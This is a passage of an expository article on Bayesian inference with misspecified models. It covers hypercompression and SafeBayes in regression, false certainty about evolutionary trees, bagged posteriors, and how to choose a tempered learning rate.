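In the experiment, Bayes had three times the optimal squared error, even though it is guaranteed a log loss nearly as low as the best hypothesis's, or lower. That guarantee seems to imply a squared error close to the optimum. For a given σ², the hypothesis with the smaller squared error has the smaller log loss, so a hypothesis with nearly the best log loss must also have nearly the best squared error.

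The explanation is that the formula applies only to single hypotheses, while a Bayesian predicts with a mixture. Each hypothesis in the class has the same noise variance at every input, but a mixture of them can have a variance that depends on the input. The hypotheses with high posterior probability have a small σ² and all predict roughly zero at X = 0, so their mixture is narrow there. At other inputs their predictions of Y differ, which makes the mixture wider. The mixture therefore approximates the uneven noise in the data.

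Grünwald and van Ommen plotted this variance in the simpler version after 50 points. At zero it was much smaller than the best hypothesis's σ², which greatly reduced the mixture's log loss on the in-liers. Elsewhere the mixture's average prediction was wrong, which increased its log loss, but by a smaller amount. Since in-liers make up half of the data, the mixture had lower log loss overall than the best hypothesis, even though it predicted Y badly at almost every input other than zero.

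The in-liers also explain why large models look attractive. They pull the estimate of the common σ² down to half the variance of the noisy points. A useless predictor always fits some of the noise by chance, and in the control experiment this improves the fit by about half a natural-log unit on average. When σ² is estimated at half the variance of the noisy points, the same chance match improves the fit by twice as much. Each added predictor also shrinks the residuals, which lowers the estimate of σ² further.

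With 50 predictors, some hypothesis can fit up to about 50 noisy points exactly. About half the data points are noisy, so an exact fit is possible up to about 100 points in total. This may be why the learner's behaviour changed abruptly at about 100 points in the only run whose log loss Grünwald and van Ommen plotted.

### Hypercompression

Here the mixture codes the data in fewer bits than the best single hypothesis in the class can, an effect called hypercompression.

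A made-up example shows how this can occur alongside bad predictions. Half of the points have X = 0 and Y = 0. At the other half, Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the true regression function is zero everywhere. The best hypothesis predicts 0 everywhere with variance 1/2. Two poor hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, also predict 0 at X = 0, but elsewhere H₁ predicts +1 and H₂ predicts −1, both with variance 1/4 at all points. Suppose the posterior gives H₁ probability 0.9 and H₂ probability 0.1.

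| Prediction from | Log loss, bits per point | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Best hypothesis | 1.55 | 0.50 |
| H₁ alone | 3.21 | 1.00 |
| H₂ alone | 3.21 | 1.00 |
| Mixture of H₁ and H₂ | 1.19 | 0.82 |

(The log losses come from probability densities. Coding Y to a fixed precision would add the same number of bits to every row.)

The mixture uses 0.35 fewer bits per point than the best hypothesis, although both of its components are far worse. It saves bits on the points at zero, where H₁ and H₂ agree, and limits the loss on the noisy points by giving some probability to both outcomes. But its average prediction for the noisy points is 0.8 instead of 0, so its squared error is 64% above the optimum. Its predictions are also overconfident, since they imply an expected squared error of 0.43.

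With only these two hypotheses, almost all the posterior weight would soon be on one of them, and the saving would disappear. The saving can last longer in a regression with many predictors, because each new noisy point has new predictor values and the hypotheses again make different predictions for it.

Hypercompression is almost impossible when the model and prior are right. If the data come from a hypothesis H, the average ratio of the mixture's probability to H's is 1, by the same calculation that shows a correct hypothesis is unlikely to fall far behind a rival. The probability that this ratio exceeds e^K is therefore at most e^(−K). This bound, called the no-hypercompression inequality, applies to an H drawn from the prior. In the plotted run, the mixture was more than 30 natural-log units (43 bits) ahead of the best hypothesis after about 90 points. If the model and prior were correct,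 the probability of such a lead would be less than one in ten trillion.

This is awkward for MDL because, when it compares whole models instead of single hypotheses, it uses codes with almost the same lengths as those of the Bayesian mixture. The model with the shortest code is usually taken to have captured the most regularity in the data, whether or not the model is true. Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that this interpretation fails under hypercompression, because the code can be much shorter than any hypothesis in the model would allow. They suggest designing codes that cannot outperform the best hypothesis on average, so that a short code would be evidence that the model contains a good hypothesis.

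Grünwald and van Ommen still recommend standard Bayes for anyone who only wants to compress data or predict with low log loss. It does poorly on squared error and at estimating its own accuracy.

### The mixability gap

The mixability gap measures how much a Bayesian gains by mixing. For each new data point,

gap = (posterior average of the hypotheses' log losses) − (log loss of the mixture).

In the made-up example, the gap is 3.21 − 1.19, or about 2.02 bits per point. The gap is never negative, and it is zero only when all hypotheses with nonzero posterior probability give the outcome the same probability. A large gap therefore means the posterior is still spread over hypotheses that make different predictions.

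A Bayesian who trusts the model should expect the gap to shrink fast. Grünwald and van Ommen prove that, under the model and prior, its expected value falls roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, so the total over all points grows very slowly. If the total grows much faster, something is probably wrong with the model. Their proof covers countable classes with bounded probability ratios and a mild condition on the prior. The regression class doesn't meet these conditions, and they offer the theorem only as an idealised case.

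The running total can show a problem that is hard to see from the gap at a single moment. Suppose again that the class contains only the 1/5 and 4/5 coins and the real coin is fair. At most moments the posterior is nearly certain of one coin, so the gap is close to zero. But in n tosses the odds return to even roughly √n times, and each return adds a fixed amount to the total. The total therefore grows like √n, much faster than a Bayesian using this model would expect.

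The gap is also why SafeBayes sets the learning rate using the posterior average of the log losses instead of the mixture's log loss. That average can't benefit from hypercompression, because no single hypothesis in the class has a lower expected log loss than the best one.

### Benign and bad misspecification

Many wrong models don't cause this harm. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, the journal version of their preprint, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) call misspecification bad if some mixture of the hypotheses is closer to the truth in KL divergence than the best single hypothesis, and benign otherwise. Misspecification is always benign in a convex class, but the regression class is not convex, for the same reason that the class of bell curves is not.

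Barron's bound implies that the posterior can fail to concentrate near the best hypothesis only under bad misspecification, provided that the data points are independent and the prior gives enough probability to hypotheses near the best one. For the posterior to fail in this way, the mixture must be closer to the truth than the best hypothesis is at many sample sizes.

Bad misspecification alone is not enough to cause the failure. The three-coin class is badly misspecified when the real coin lands heads 30% of the time, because a mixture of the 1/5 coin and the fair coin matches the real coin exactly on a single toss, but the posterior still converges on the 1/5 coin. A posterior can fail to converge when many rivals fit well by chance, as in the high-dimensional regressions.

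In the supplement, Grünwald and van Ommen describe a milder problem, spurious compression, in which the mixture predicts about as well as the best hypothesis but consists of hypotheses that are much worse. The posterior then gives little information about which hypotheses are good. This can happen even when the class contains the truth, as in examples by Tong Zhang and by Csiszár and Shields. Any learning rate below 1 fixes the problem in those examples, while the regression experiment needs one well below 1.

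### Changing the priors and the data

Grünwald and van Ommen varied the experiment in many ways to see what the failure depends on. The results were indistinguishable when they used a uniform prior on the number of predictors, placed the easy points elsewhere on the true regression function, or drew the predictors from a uniform instead of a normal distribution.

Other priors on the coefficients didn't reliably prevent the failure. When half of the points were easy, standard Bayes did well in model averaging with a prior that followed the recommendations of Raftery and colleagues, a standard reference. When Grünwald and van Ommen raised that share to 75%, the failure returned, with squared errors 20 times as large as before. The g-prior, a popular choice for comparing regression models, didn't handle the data satisfactorily at any setting they tried.

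Fixing σ² at three times its best value did prevent the failure in model averaging. This fits the explanation above, because a mixture's variance at any input can't be smaller than the σ² its hypotheses share. When σ² was fixed at one third of its best value, hypercompression was still possible, and standard Bayes failed again.

The easy points don't have to be exactly zero for the problems to appear. In another variation they were random, with predictors and noise five times smaller than at the other points, and the same problems appeared on a smaller scale. The problems were smaller still when the easy points were exactly zero but made up only a quarter of the data.

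Making the signal stronger helped most. When the true coefficients were ten times as large, standard Bayes had about the same squared error as SafeBayes, and all the methods found the right model shortly after 50 data points. The failure is worst when the real effects are small compared with the noise.

### Other ways of choosing a model

The problem also affects non-Bayesian methods. Grünwald and van Ommen tried AIC and BIC, two formulas that score a model by its fit minus a penalty for its number of parameters, and several forms of cross-validation. AIC and generalized cross-validation, a shortcut formula, did about as badly as standard Bayes and recovered less well. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests each point on a model trained on all the others, often kept choosing models that were too large. BIC and tenfold cross-validation eventually found the right model. But with fewer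 than 150 data points, none of these methods was competitive with SafeBayes. Their errors rose before falling, while SafeBayes's error fell from the start.

Cross-validation can also choose the learning rate η, but how well this works depends on the loss used. When Grünwald and van Ommen chose η by leave-one-out squared error, the predictions were about as good as those of SafeBayes, though the learner's estimate of its own accuracy was a little worse. When they used the log loss of the Bayesian mixture instead, the results were terrible. Hypercompression gives the mixture a low log loss at the learning rates where it predicts Y badly, so cross-validation with this loss selects those rates.

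The usual Bayesian approach, which chooses the η that makes the data most probable, failed for the same reason. The negative log of that probability is the mixture's total log loss, so the approach favours values of η near 1.

### Real data

Grünwald and van Ommen describe their setting as "admittedly very 'evilly chosen'". Anyone who plotted the data would probably notice the pile of points at zero and use a better model. In the preprint, they said they didn't know whether bad misspecification also occurs in real data, where it might be harder to spot.

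In 2014, Grünwald and van Ommen knew of only one test on real data. In a master's thesis, Jansen (2013) tried a learning-rate method on several data sets, and standard Bayes did somewhat better on most of them. Grünwald and van Ommen didn't consider this a real test, because the method was a hybrid of two versions of SafeBayes and had done poorly in their own wrong-model experiment.

By 2017, however, a thesis by Rianne de Heide had found the same overfitting in daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and air pollution measurements from London. The noise in both data sets appears to be uneven, and SafeBayes did substantially better than standard Bayes.

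*Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (De Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2019) then showed that standard Bayes can fail even with a prior meant to prevent overfitting by pushing most coefficients towards zero. One such prior, the Bayesian lasso, had made standard Bayes work in an example from the original study, but it failed when the predictors were changed to sine and cosine waves. With 50 data points and about 200 coefficients, the model fitted the noise even though the true function was zero. The variance of its predictions was small near the data points and large elsewhere, the pattern behind hypercompression. With η = 0.25, the variance was almost constant and the fit was excellent.

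De Heide and colleagues also report that the lasso and another such method, the horseshoe, fail on two real data sets, where a well-chosen learning rate does much better. The failure is therefore hard to dismiss as a product of artificial data, but we can't tell how common it is from a few data sets studied by closely connected researchers.

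## Evolutionary trees: near-certainty about equally wrong models

Biologists who use Bayesian inference to reconstruct the family tree of a group of species often get one tree with a posterior probability close to 100%. Repeating the analysis with other genes or another model of evolution sometimes gives a different tree, also at close to 100%. A likely reason is that all the hypotheses they compare are wrong by nearly the same amount. Almost all the posterior probability then goes to one of them, and which one is a matter of chance.

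### Two equally wrong coins

Grünwald and van Ommen show the effect with a fair coin and a class that contains only the 20% and 80% coins. With equal priors, the log odds in favour of the 80% coin are

L = 2 × (heads − tails) bits.

In n tosses of a fair coin, the gap between heads and tails is typically about √n, so L is typically about 2√n bits in either direction. After 1,000 tosses this is about 63 bits, or odds of 2⁶³ to 1. About 92% of data sets of this size give one of the coins a posterior probability above 99%, and each coin is favoured equally often. The evidence per toss shrinks towards zero, as it should, but the posterior depends on the total evidence.

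Now suppose the real coin lands heads 60% of the time. The 80% coin is the best available hypothesis, and the posterior converges on it, but slowly. After 50 tosses its expected lead is 20 bits, chance typically moves the lead by 14, and the worse coin is level or ahead with probability 0.1. If the real coin were the 80% coin itself, the expected lead would be 60 bits and this probability would be about two in a million. (Grünwald and van Ommen print 2 × 10⁻⁵, but the exact binomial figure is ten times smaller.)

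The problem disappears here if the class contains every coin between 20% and 80%. But filling in the gaps doesn't always work, since the regression classes had no gaps and still failed.

### The good, the bad and the ugly

In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) worked out what happens in large data sets when two models are equally close to the truth. They measured each model's distance from the truth by KL divergence, with any adjustable parameters set to their best-fitting values. They found three possible outcomes.

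| Posterior probability of a model | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Settles at one value ("good") | The models are identical, or overlap where they fit best | The coin is fair. One model allows 40–60% heads and the other allows any percentage. The narrower model settles at 5/6. |
| Varies between data sets, anywhere from 0 to 1 ("bad") | The models differ, but their best-fitting versions make the same predictions | A balance is accurate. One model assumes that it reads too low by an unknown amount, the other that it reads too high. |
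| Is close to 0 or close to 1 ("ugly") | The models are equally wrong, and their best-fitting versions make different predictions | The coin is fair. One model has 40% heads and the other 60%. |

The balance example is less serious than it looks, because both models would estimate an error close to zero, and anyone who checked the estimates would see that the models agree. If two models still disagree when each is fitted as well as possible, checking the estimates would not reveal the problem. Yang and Zhu consider this second case the most relevant to science, because rival scientific models are usually all simplifications.

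In the 40% against 60% example, 27% of data sets with 1,000 tosses leave both hypotheses with a probability between 1% and 99%. With a million tosses, only 0.9% do.

Exact ties are rare in practice, but near-ties cause similar problems. If a fair coin is tossed and the two hypotheses are that it lands heads 42% and 60% of the time, the 42% hypothesis is closer to the truth and eventually gets nearly all the probability. Yet at 1,000 tosses, the 60% hypothesis has a probability above 99% in 14.8% of data sets, and this happens in more than 1% of data sets at every size from 36 to 11,611 tosses. Such near-certainty in the worse hypothesis doesn't occur when both hypotheses err in the same direction, as with 40% and 42%.

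### Conflicting trees

A typical analysis uses DNA sequences from several species, lined up so that each column, or site, can be compared across them. Each hypothesis combines a tree with a model of how DNA changes along its branches. One of the trees may be true, but the model is always a simplification, so every combination is wrong.

According to Yang and Zhu, the first Bayesian analysis of evolutionary trees gave a plausible tree of five great apes a probability of 0.9999, from only 739 sites. Probabilities of 100% later became so common that biologists often report only those below 100%. Some of these high probabilities must be spurious, because the preferred tree can change with the model of evolution, the choice of species, or the use of protein sequences instead of the DNA that encodes them.

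Biologists also measure support with the bootstrap. They resample the sites at random, find the best tree for each new data set, and count how often a group of species appears. Mar, Harlow and Ragan (2005) found in *Bayesian and maximum likelihood phylogenetic analyses of protein sequence data* that posterior probabilities reached 100% for groups with bootstrap support of only about 80%. The two methods measure different things, so this gap alone can't show which is wrong. But when conflicting trees each get a posterior probability of 100%, that is clear evidence against the posterior probabilities.

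One rival explanation is that neighbouring sites influence each other, so the data contain less information than the models assume. Yang and Zhu object that this should make the problem worse in protein-coding genes, but noncoding regions give more extreme probabilities. They accept that some conflicts are real, because different genes can have different histories.

To test their explanation, they simulated DNA from four species that had all separated at the same moment, which gives a star-shaped tree. Some sites evolved faster than others. They then analysed the data with a model that wrongly assumes every site evolves at the same rate, and compared the three possible trees in which the species split two ways at a time. Under this model, each of the three fits best with a short inner branch that the star tree doesn't have. The three trees therefore make different predictions and are equally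 wrong. Most biologists would want each to get a probability of 1/3.

In a second simulation, one of the three trees was true but had a very short inner branch. Yang and Zhu generated 1,000 data sets of each size.

| Sites | Star tree true: one of the three trees above 99% | Two-way tree true: a wrong tree above 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9% | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 45.0% | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 77.3% | 9.7% |
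| 1,000,000 | 91.9% | 0% |
| 10,000,000 | 97.0% | 0% |

When one tree is true, enough data solve the problem, but increasing the data from 1,000 to 10,000 sites makes it worse. At 10,000 sites, the true tree gets a probability below 1% in a quarter of the data sets. When the true tree is a star tree, more data only increase the false certainty. Earlier studies of star trees used a correct model of evolution, under which the probabilities vary widely between data sets but don't converge to 0 and 1.

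Biologists have proposed two changes to the prior. One gives the star tree some probability, which is like adding the fair coin to the class. This removes the paradox, but it may be biologically implausible for several species to separate at exactly the same moment. The other makes the prior favour shorter inner branches as the data grow. Its drawback is that the prior then depends on the sample size, as does the noise prior that would repair Bayesian classification. With either change, the posterior is extremely sensitive to the details of the prior.

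### When to expect overconfidence

The same problem occurs in economics. In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) re-examined a prominent study in which the economists Smets and Wouters compared nine versions of a model of the economy. One version had a posterior probability of 99%. Oelrich and colleagues resampled blocks of the original time series to make 1,000 new data sets. Only 35% of these gave any version a probability above 99%, and the winners included five different versions. Smets and Wouters continued with their base version, which had a probability of 1%.

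The other study used brain scans to find where the sound signal enters a network of three brain regions when people listen to speech. The posterior gave one region a probability of 1.00, but some resampled data sets gave conclusive evidence for another.

Oelrich and colleagues then calculated how much the evidence varies between data sets. The Bayes factor is the number by which the data multiply the prior odds between two models. For two linear regressions that assume the same known noise variance,

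variance of the log Bayes factor = r d² + ½ r² c.

Here r is the real noise variance divided by the assumed one. The quantity d² is the squared difference between the models' best predictions, summed over the data points and divided by the assumed noise variance, and c is roughly the number of parameters the models don't share.

Suppose two models are equally far from the truth, have one unshared parameter each, and make predictions that differ by one assumed standard deviation at each of 100 points. Then r = 1, d² = 100 and c = 2. The log Bayes factor averages zero but has a standard deviation of about 10 natural-log units, so odds of 22,000 to 1 in either direction are ordinary. If the real noise variance is four times the assumed one, that standard deviation doubles to about 20, and typical odds reach hundreds of millions to one.

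The formula doesn't directly include how wrong the models are, but very wrong models can differ more from each other, which increases d². Comparing a few very different models is therefore riskier than comparing many similar ones. Still, the versions of the economic model looked similar and produced false certainty. Oelrich and colleagues attribute this to the economic model's seven output series, because a small change in a model can matter a lot for some combinations of them.

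### Averaging over resampled data

The bagged posterior applies the bootstrap to Bayesian inference. The analyst draws observations from the data at random, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all, then computes the posterior for this new data set. The analyst repeats this about 100 times and averages the posteriors. Biologists suggested the method in the early 2000s, and Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, worked out its theory for choosing between models.

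In the two-coin example, averaging the posterior over resampled data sets makes it less confident. Suppose 1,000 tosses give 520 heads, a lead of 40. A fair coin produces a lead at least this large, for heads or tails, in about one data set in five, yet the ordinary posterior favours the 80% coin by 2⁸⁰ to 1. In the resampled data sets, the lead has a standard deviation of about 32 around its original value, so tails come out ahead in roughly 10% of them. The posterior for nearly every resample gives almost all the probability to one coin or the other, but the average gives the 80% coin a probability of only about 90%.

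This is still too much confidence in a coin that is no better than its rival. Huggins and Miller prove that, for two equally good models, the ordinary posterior probability ends up at 0 or 1, while the bagged one is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Smaller resamples bring the bagged probability closer to 1/2. With 178 tosses in each resample, the 80% coin gets a probability of about 70%. If the resample size grows more slowly than the number of observations N, but faster than √N, the probability converges to 1/2. Huggins and Miller suggest a resample size of N^0.95 by default and N^0.75 when the models are clearly wrong and data are plentiful.

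Bagging also helps when one model is somewhat better. If its expected lead is twice the standard deviation of that lead, the ordinary posterior still gives almost everything to the worse model in about one large data set in 44. With full-size resamples, Huggins and Miller's theorem implies that the better model's bagged probability falls below 10% in only about one in 2,000. (Their paper prints an even smaller figure.)

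Huggins and Miller tested the method on DNA from 13 whale species and the hippopotamus, with 10,605 sites. They analysed it under four models of DNA change and a fifth model for the corresponding proteins, and measured how much the most probable trees overlapped. Under ordinary Bayesian inference, the simplest model's trees overlapped by 0.2% or less with those from every other model. With full-size resamples, its overlap with the other DNA models rose to between 31% and 52%. They also split the sites into two halves and compared the simplest model's trees from each half. Resampling raised that overlap from 0% to between 21% and 32%.

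The protein model improved much less, with an overlap between halves of at most 1.5%. Where two models already agreed closely, bagging reduced their overlap, in one case from 99% to between 79% and 89%.

A method could achieve overlap just by spreading its probability over a huge number of trees, so Huggins and Miller checked the two trees preferred by the most flexible DNA model. The bagged posteriors of all four DNA models still gave those trees substantial probability. This result supports the method, but it shows only that the analyses agree, not that the preferred trees are true.

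The main drawback of bagging is that it requires computing about 100 posteriors instead of one, although the computations can run in parallel. Bagging also slightly overstates uncertainty when one of the models is correct, and the theory covers only independent observations.

*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) proposes a posterior that stays spread out when the model is wrong, if this improves its predictions. For the fair coin, an equal mixture of the 20% and 80% coins gives heads the correct 50% probability on each toss, which is a good reason to keep both. But a mixture can predict well even when the hypotheses in it are poor, as happened with hypercompression in the regression experiments.

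A wrong prior can cause false certainty too. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports that, under a wrong prior, some false hypotheses often get high posterior probabilities. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), a review, describes a wrong model as somewhat more troublesome than a wrong prior in model classes with finitely many parameters, because the prior's influence fades as data accumulate.

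### False certainty and inconsistency

When the hypotheses are equally wrong, choosing any of them gives the same KL divergence, but it is a mistake to be certain about the choice. That certainty can badly mislead a biologist, because trees with the same KL divergence imply different histories. In the Grünwald-Langford problem, by contrast, the hypotheses are not equally wrong, and MDL keeps choosing classifiers with an error of 0.3 when one with an error of 0.2 is available.

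Repeating the analysis on new data can expose false certainty, because the winning model changes. Repetition is less useful against an error that always favors the same wrong tree, such as long-branch attraction, in which an analysis wrongly groups two species because both have changed a great deal. *Long-Branch Attraction Bias and Inconsistency in Bayesian Phylogenetics* describes earlier findings that the posterior probability of the wrong grouping tends to be too high when the two long branches belong to different parts of the true tree.

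Bagging wouldn't solve the Grünwald-Langford problem either. A full-size resample of 1,000 examples contains only about 632 distinct ones, about 379 of them hard. Naming a bad classifier that gets them all right takes roughly 400 bits, while the good classifier still needs about 722. A bad classifier therefore wins in almost every resample, by an even larger margin than on the original data.

Giving the data a fixed lower weight can help against overfitting, but it doesn't prevent near-certainty about equally wrong models. With two equally wrong coin models, a learning rate of 1/2 only reduces the typical log odds after n tosses from 2√n bits to √n bits, which still grows without limit.

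## Tempered posteriors and the SafeBayes algorithm

A learning rate below 1 can keep infinitely many bad hypotheses from outweighing a good one, but it doesn't stop a learner from becoming certain about one of several equally wrong models. How small the rate has to be depends on the true process, which the learner doesn't know. SafeBayes chooses a value by checking how well each candidate rate would have predicted the data, one point at a time.

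### Why an exponent below 1 helps

Let H* be the best available hypothesis and H a worse one. With learning rate η, H overtakes H* when

P(H) × R^η > P(H*), where R = P(D|H) / P(D|H*).

Suppose that, for every bad hypothesis H, the average of R^η for a single observation is at most ρ. For n independent observations the average is then at most ρⁿ, so by Markov's inequality the probability that H is ahead is at most ρⁿ × P(H)/P(H*). The prior probabilities of the bad hypotheses add up to at most 1, so the probability that any of them is ahead is at most ρⁿ/P(H*), however many there are. For example, if H* has a prior of 1/1000 and ρ is 0.95, this probability is below 4% after 200 observations.

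The argument works only if ρ is below 1. When H* is the true process, ρ is below 1 for any η strictly between 0 and 1, but it equals 1 at η = 1, so the bound never shrinks there. For example, if the true coin lands heads 20% of the time and the rival is a fair coin, ρ is 0.949 at η = 1/2. Proofs are therefore much easier with an exponent even slightly below 1. Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover's 1991 theorems for two-part MDL, which Grünwald and van Ommen cite, need extra assumptions only at η = 1.

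When the model class is wrong, an η slightly below 1 may not be small enough. Suppose the hypotheses are again the 1/5 coin and the fair coin, and the real coin lands heads 30% of the time. The 1/5 coin is the better hypothesis, but ρ for the fair coin is below 1 only if η is below about 0.26. This limit is about 0.61 if the real coin lands heads 25% of the time, and it falls to zero as the real rate approaches 34%, where the two hypotheses are equally wrong. Standard Bayes still finds the better coin here because the class is so small. In a class with endless rivals, a learner can't tell which η is safe without knowing the truth.

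The central condition requires the average of R^η to be at most 1 for every rival. De Heide and colleagues found that when the data and the model are both normal distributions but the model assumes the wrong variance, the largest η that satisfies this condition is the assumed variance divided by the real one. Suppose the model assumes a variance of 1 and the real variance is 4. After 100 observations, standard Bayes gives the mean a standard deviation of 0.1, but the sample average has a standard deviation of 0.2, so the 95% interval contains the true mean only 67% of the time. With η = 1/4, the interval has the right width.

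De Heide and colleagues also quote a theorem by Grünwald and Mehta for learning rates below the largest safe value, η̄:

expected squared distance from the best hypothesis ≤ [η / (η̄ − η)] × expected complexity.

The distance is a special one, but under further conditions ordinary measures such as KL divergence can replace it. The complexity is the posterior's average excess loss on the data plus D(posterior‖prior)/(ηn). Because of the division by η, a small learning rate also has a drawback, since the learner needs more data to move away from its prior. The factor in brackets grows without bound as η approaches η̄ and equals 1 at η = η̄/2.

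De Heide and colleagues proved that some positive η̄ exists for generalized linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. Their proof allows badly wrong assumptions about the noise, but the model must contain the correct average of Y for each input, and extreme values of Y must be exponentially rare. They suspect that the requirement on the average is often unnecessary, but the central condition can fail without the requirement on extreme values.

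### The threshold in the classification example

In the Grünwald-Langford problem with 1,000 examples, the good classifier takes about 722 bits, almost all of them to encode the labels. A bad classifier that makes no errors on those examples takes about 600 bits, all of them to specify the classifier. Tempering multiplies only the label bits by η, so the good classifier has a shorter total than this bad one when 722η is below 600, or η is below about 0.83.

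At lower learning rates, mistakes add less to the total, so another bad classifier that makes a few mistakes but has a much shorter name can have a lower total. If it errs on a fraction q of the hard examples, its name takes about 600 × (1 − H(q)) bits and the labels take 1,000 × H(0.6q) bits.

| Mistakes on the 600 hard examples | Bits for the name | Bits for the labels | Good classifier wins when η is below |
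|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 30 | 428 | 194 | 0.81 |
| 54 | 338 | 303 | 0.81 |
| 90 | 234 | 436 | 0.82 |
| 120 | 167 | 529 | 0.87 |

The strongest rival makes about 54 mistakes, and the threshold is 0.807. (These counts leave out terms that grow only slowly with the sample. With the prior used earlier, those terms raise the threshold to about 0.86 at 1,000 examples, but it approaches 0.807 as the data grow.)

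The central condition is stricter and holds here only for η up to about 0.39. It requires an average ratio of at most 1 against every rival, which is sufficient for success but not necessary. A learner relying on the theorem would therefore use less than half the learning rate that this problem allows.

A different problem needs a lower learning rate. If the good classifier misclassifies 1% of examples and the bad ones misclassify 2%, the threshold falls from 0.81 to about 0.48. Zhu and Srebro showed that no fixed learning rate works for all such problems.

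### How SafeBayes chooses the learning rate

Grünwald introduced SafeBayes in 2012, and Grünwald and van Ommen adapted it to linear regression. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a grid of learning rates. In the main experiments it was 1, 2^(−1/3), 2^(−2/3) and so on down to 2^(−8), or 25 values.
2. For one value of η, compute the tempered posterior from all the data points before the i-th. For the first point this is just the prior.
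3. Calculate the expected log loss on the i-th point of a single hypothesis drawn at random from that posterior.
4. Add this loss to a running total and move on to the next point.
5. Do the same for every η on the grid, and choose the one with the smallest total. If several tie, choose the largest.

The quantity to minimise is therefore

Σ E[−log P(zᵢ|H)], with H drawn from the tempered posterior given z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁.

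Each step scores a prediction of a real observation that the posterior has not yet used. A learning rate that lets the posterior fit noise in the first 50 points gets a worse score on the 51st, because the new point has different noise. The test works because the new point comes from the world, and neither the learner nor its choice of η can influence it.

The usual Bayesian method is almost the same. It picks the η that gives the data the highest marginal likelihood, the probability of all the data under the mixture. This amounts to minimising

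Σ −log E[P(zᵢ|H)].

The SafeBayes score differs from the mixture's score only in the order of the logarithm and the expectation. Suppose the posterior is split evenly between a coin with a 20% chance of heads and one with an 80% chance. The mixture gives heads a probability of 50%, so its loss is 1 bit for either outcome. A coin drawn at random from the posterior has a loss of 0.32 bits if the outcome is its more likely one and 2.32 bits if it isn't, so the SafeBayes score is the average, 1.32 bits. Useful disagreement among the hypotheses improves the mixture's score even if none of them is any good, but the SafeBayes score is low only when the individual hypotheses predict well.

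This is why choosing the learning rate η by marginal likelihood tends to give values near 1 under hypercompression. In Bayesian ridge regression, for example, 1/η has the same effect on the predicted Y as the penalty that keeps coefficients small, which statisticians often set by marginal likelihood. In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, this method was the best in every respect when the model was right, but it failed when the model was wrong.

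Grünwald and van Ommen explain the SafeBayes score as the sum of two losses. One is the log loss of a modified mixture, −(1/η) log E[P(zᵢ|H)^η], which falls as η rises. The other is the extra loss from predicting with one hypothesis at a time, which tends to grow with η. Over the first 100 points of the main regression experiment, the extra loss rose suddenly around η = 0.5, and the sum was lowest near η = 0.4 in most runs.

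The classification example shows how strong the signal can be. At η = 1 the posterior favours bad classifiers with near-perfect records and an estimated noise rate close to zero. These classifiers get 30% of new labels wrong. If the model doesn't allow noise rates below 1%, each mistake adds 6.6 bits to the loss, so the average loss is about 2 bits per label, compared with 0.72 for the good classifier. A learning rate low enough to favour the good classifier would soon have a much lower total loss.

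There is no such signal when the hypotheses are equally wrong. If the real coin is fair and the class contains only the 20% and 80% coins, both have an expected loss of 1.32 bits on every toss. The expected total is the same at every η, so the learning rate SafeBayes picks depends on chance.

### The 2012 guarantee

Grünwald's theorem covers model classes of any size, including those with infinitely many parameters. As Grünwald and van Ommen summarise it, the learner finds the best available hypothesis if the prior gives enough probability to hypotheses close to that one, and if there is a fixed limit on the ratio between the probabilities that any two hypotheses assign to the same observation. In several settings, a suitable prior also makes the learner converge as fast as any method can.

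The limit on the ratios is strong enough to exclude ordinary linear regression from the theorem, because the ratio of two normal densities with different means grows without bound in the tails. The theorem should still cover the Grünwald-Langford problem if the model keeps noise rates away from 0 and 1. Grünwald and van Ommen think a better proof could very likely do without the limit.

The guarantee also applies to the average of all the tempered posteriors computed along the way, including early ones based on very little data. Grünwald and van Ommen call this averaging awkward and suspect that only the proof needs it. In their experiments, it made SafeBayes a little smoother but not consistently better. Averaging helped standard Bayes considerably when the model was wrong, but not enough to make it competitive with SafeBayes.

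SafeBayes scores the data in sequence, so reordering the data can change the chosen η. It is also slow, because 100 data points and 25 learning rates require computing 2,500 posteriors.

### SafeBayes in regression

In the polynomial example with half of the points at zero, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted very well from the same 100 points that standard Bayes overfitted. In the main experiments, it soon found the four real predictors, and adding another 50 useless predictors hardly affected it.

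When the model was right, SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard Bayes in model averaging. In ridge regression it did better, which surprised Grünwald and van Ommen. The prior implied much larger coefficients than the real ones, and a lower learning rate gave more weight to the prior, which was centered at zero. When they drew the true coefficients from the prior instead, standard Bayes did at least as well as any other method. SafeBayes then usually selected a learning rate of 1/2 or 1/4 and did only a little worse.

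Grünwald and van Ommen also tested a variant that replaces the randomly drawn hypothesis with one whose parameters are the posterior averages. It usually had a smaller squared error than the original but underestimated its accuracy. The original procedure was sometimes worse than standard Bayes when the model fixed the noise variance in advance, because the procedure's score depended on the assumed variance.

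De Heide and colleagues found a similar benefit in logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome. They made half of the examples uninformative and added 25 predictors that had no effect. Setting η to 0.125 gave a substantially lower expected log loss than standard Bayes.

The gains on their real data were modest. For daily maximum temperatures in Seattle, SafeBayes with the Bayesian lasso had a mean squared error of 6.04, against 6.16 for the standard Bayesian lasso and 6.53 for the horseshoe. For nitrogen dioxide in London, the errors were 1,142, 1,201 and 1,169, in the same order. SafeBayes reduced the standard Bayesian lasso's error by 2% and 5%, far less than in the simulations built to make standard Bayes fail.

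### Other ways to choose the learning rate

Some statisticians see the learning rate as a necessary part of any update that uses a loss. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker argued in 2016 that a learner who cares about a particular loss should update by

posterior ∝ exp(−η × total loss) × prior.

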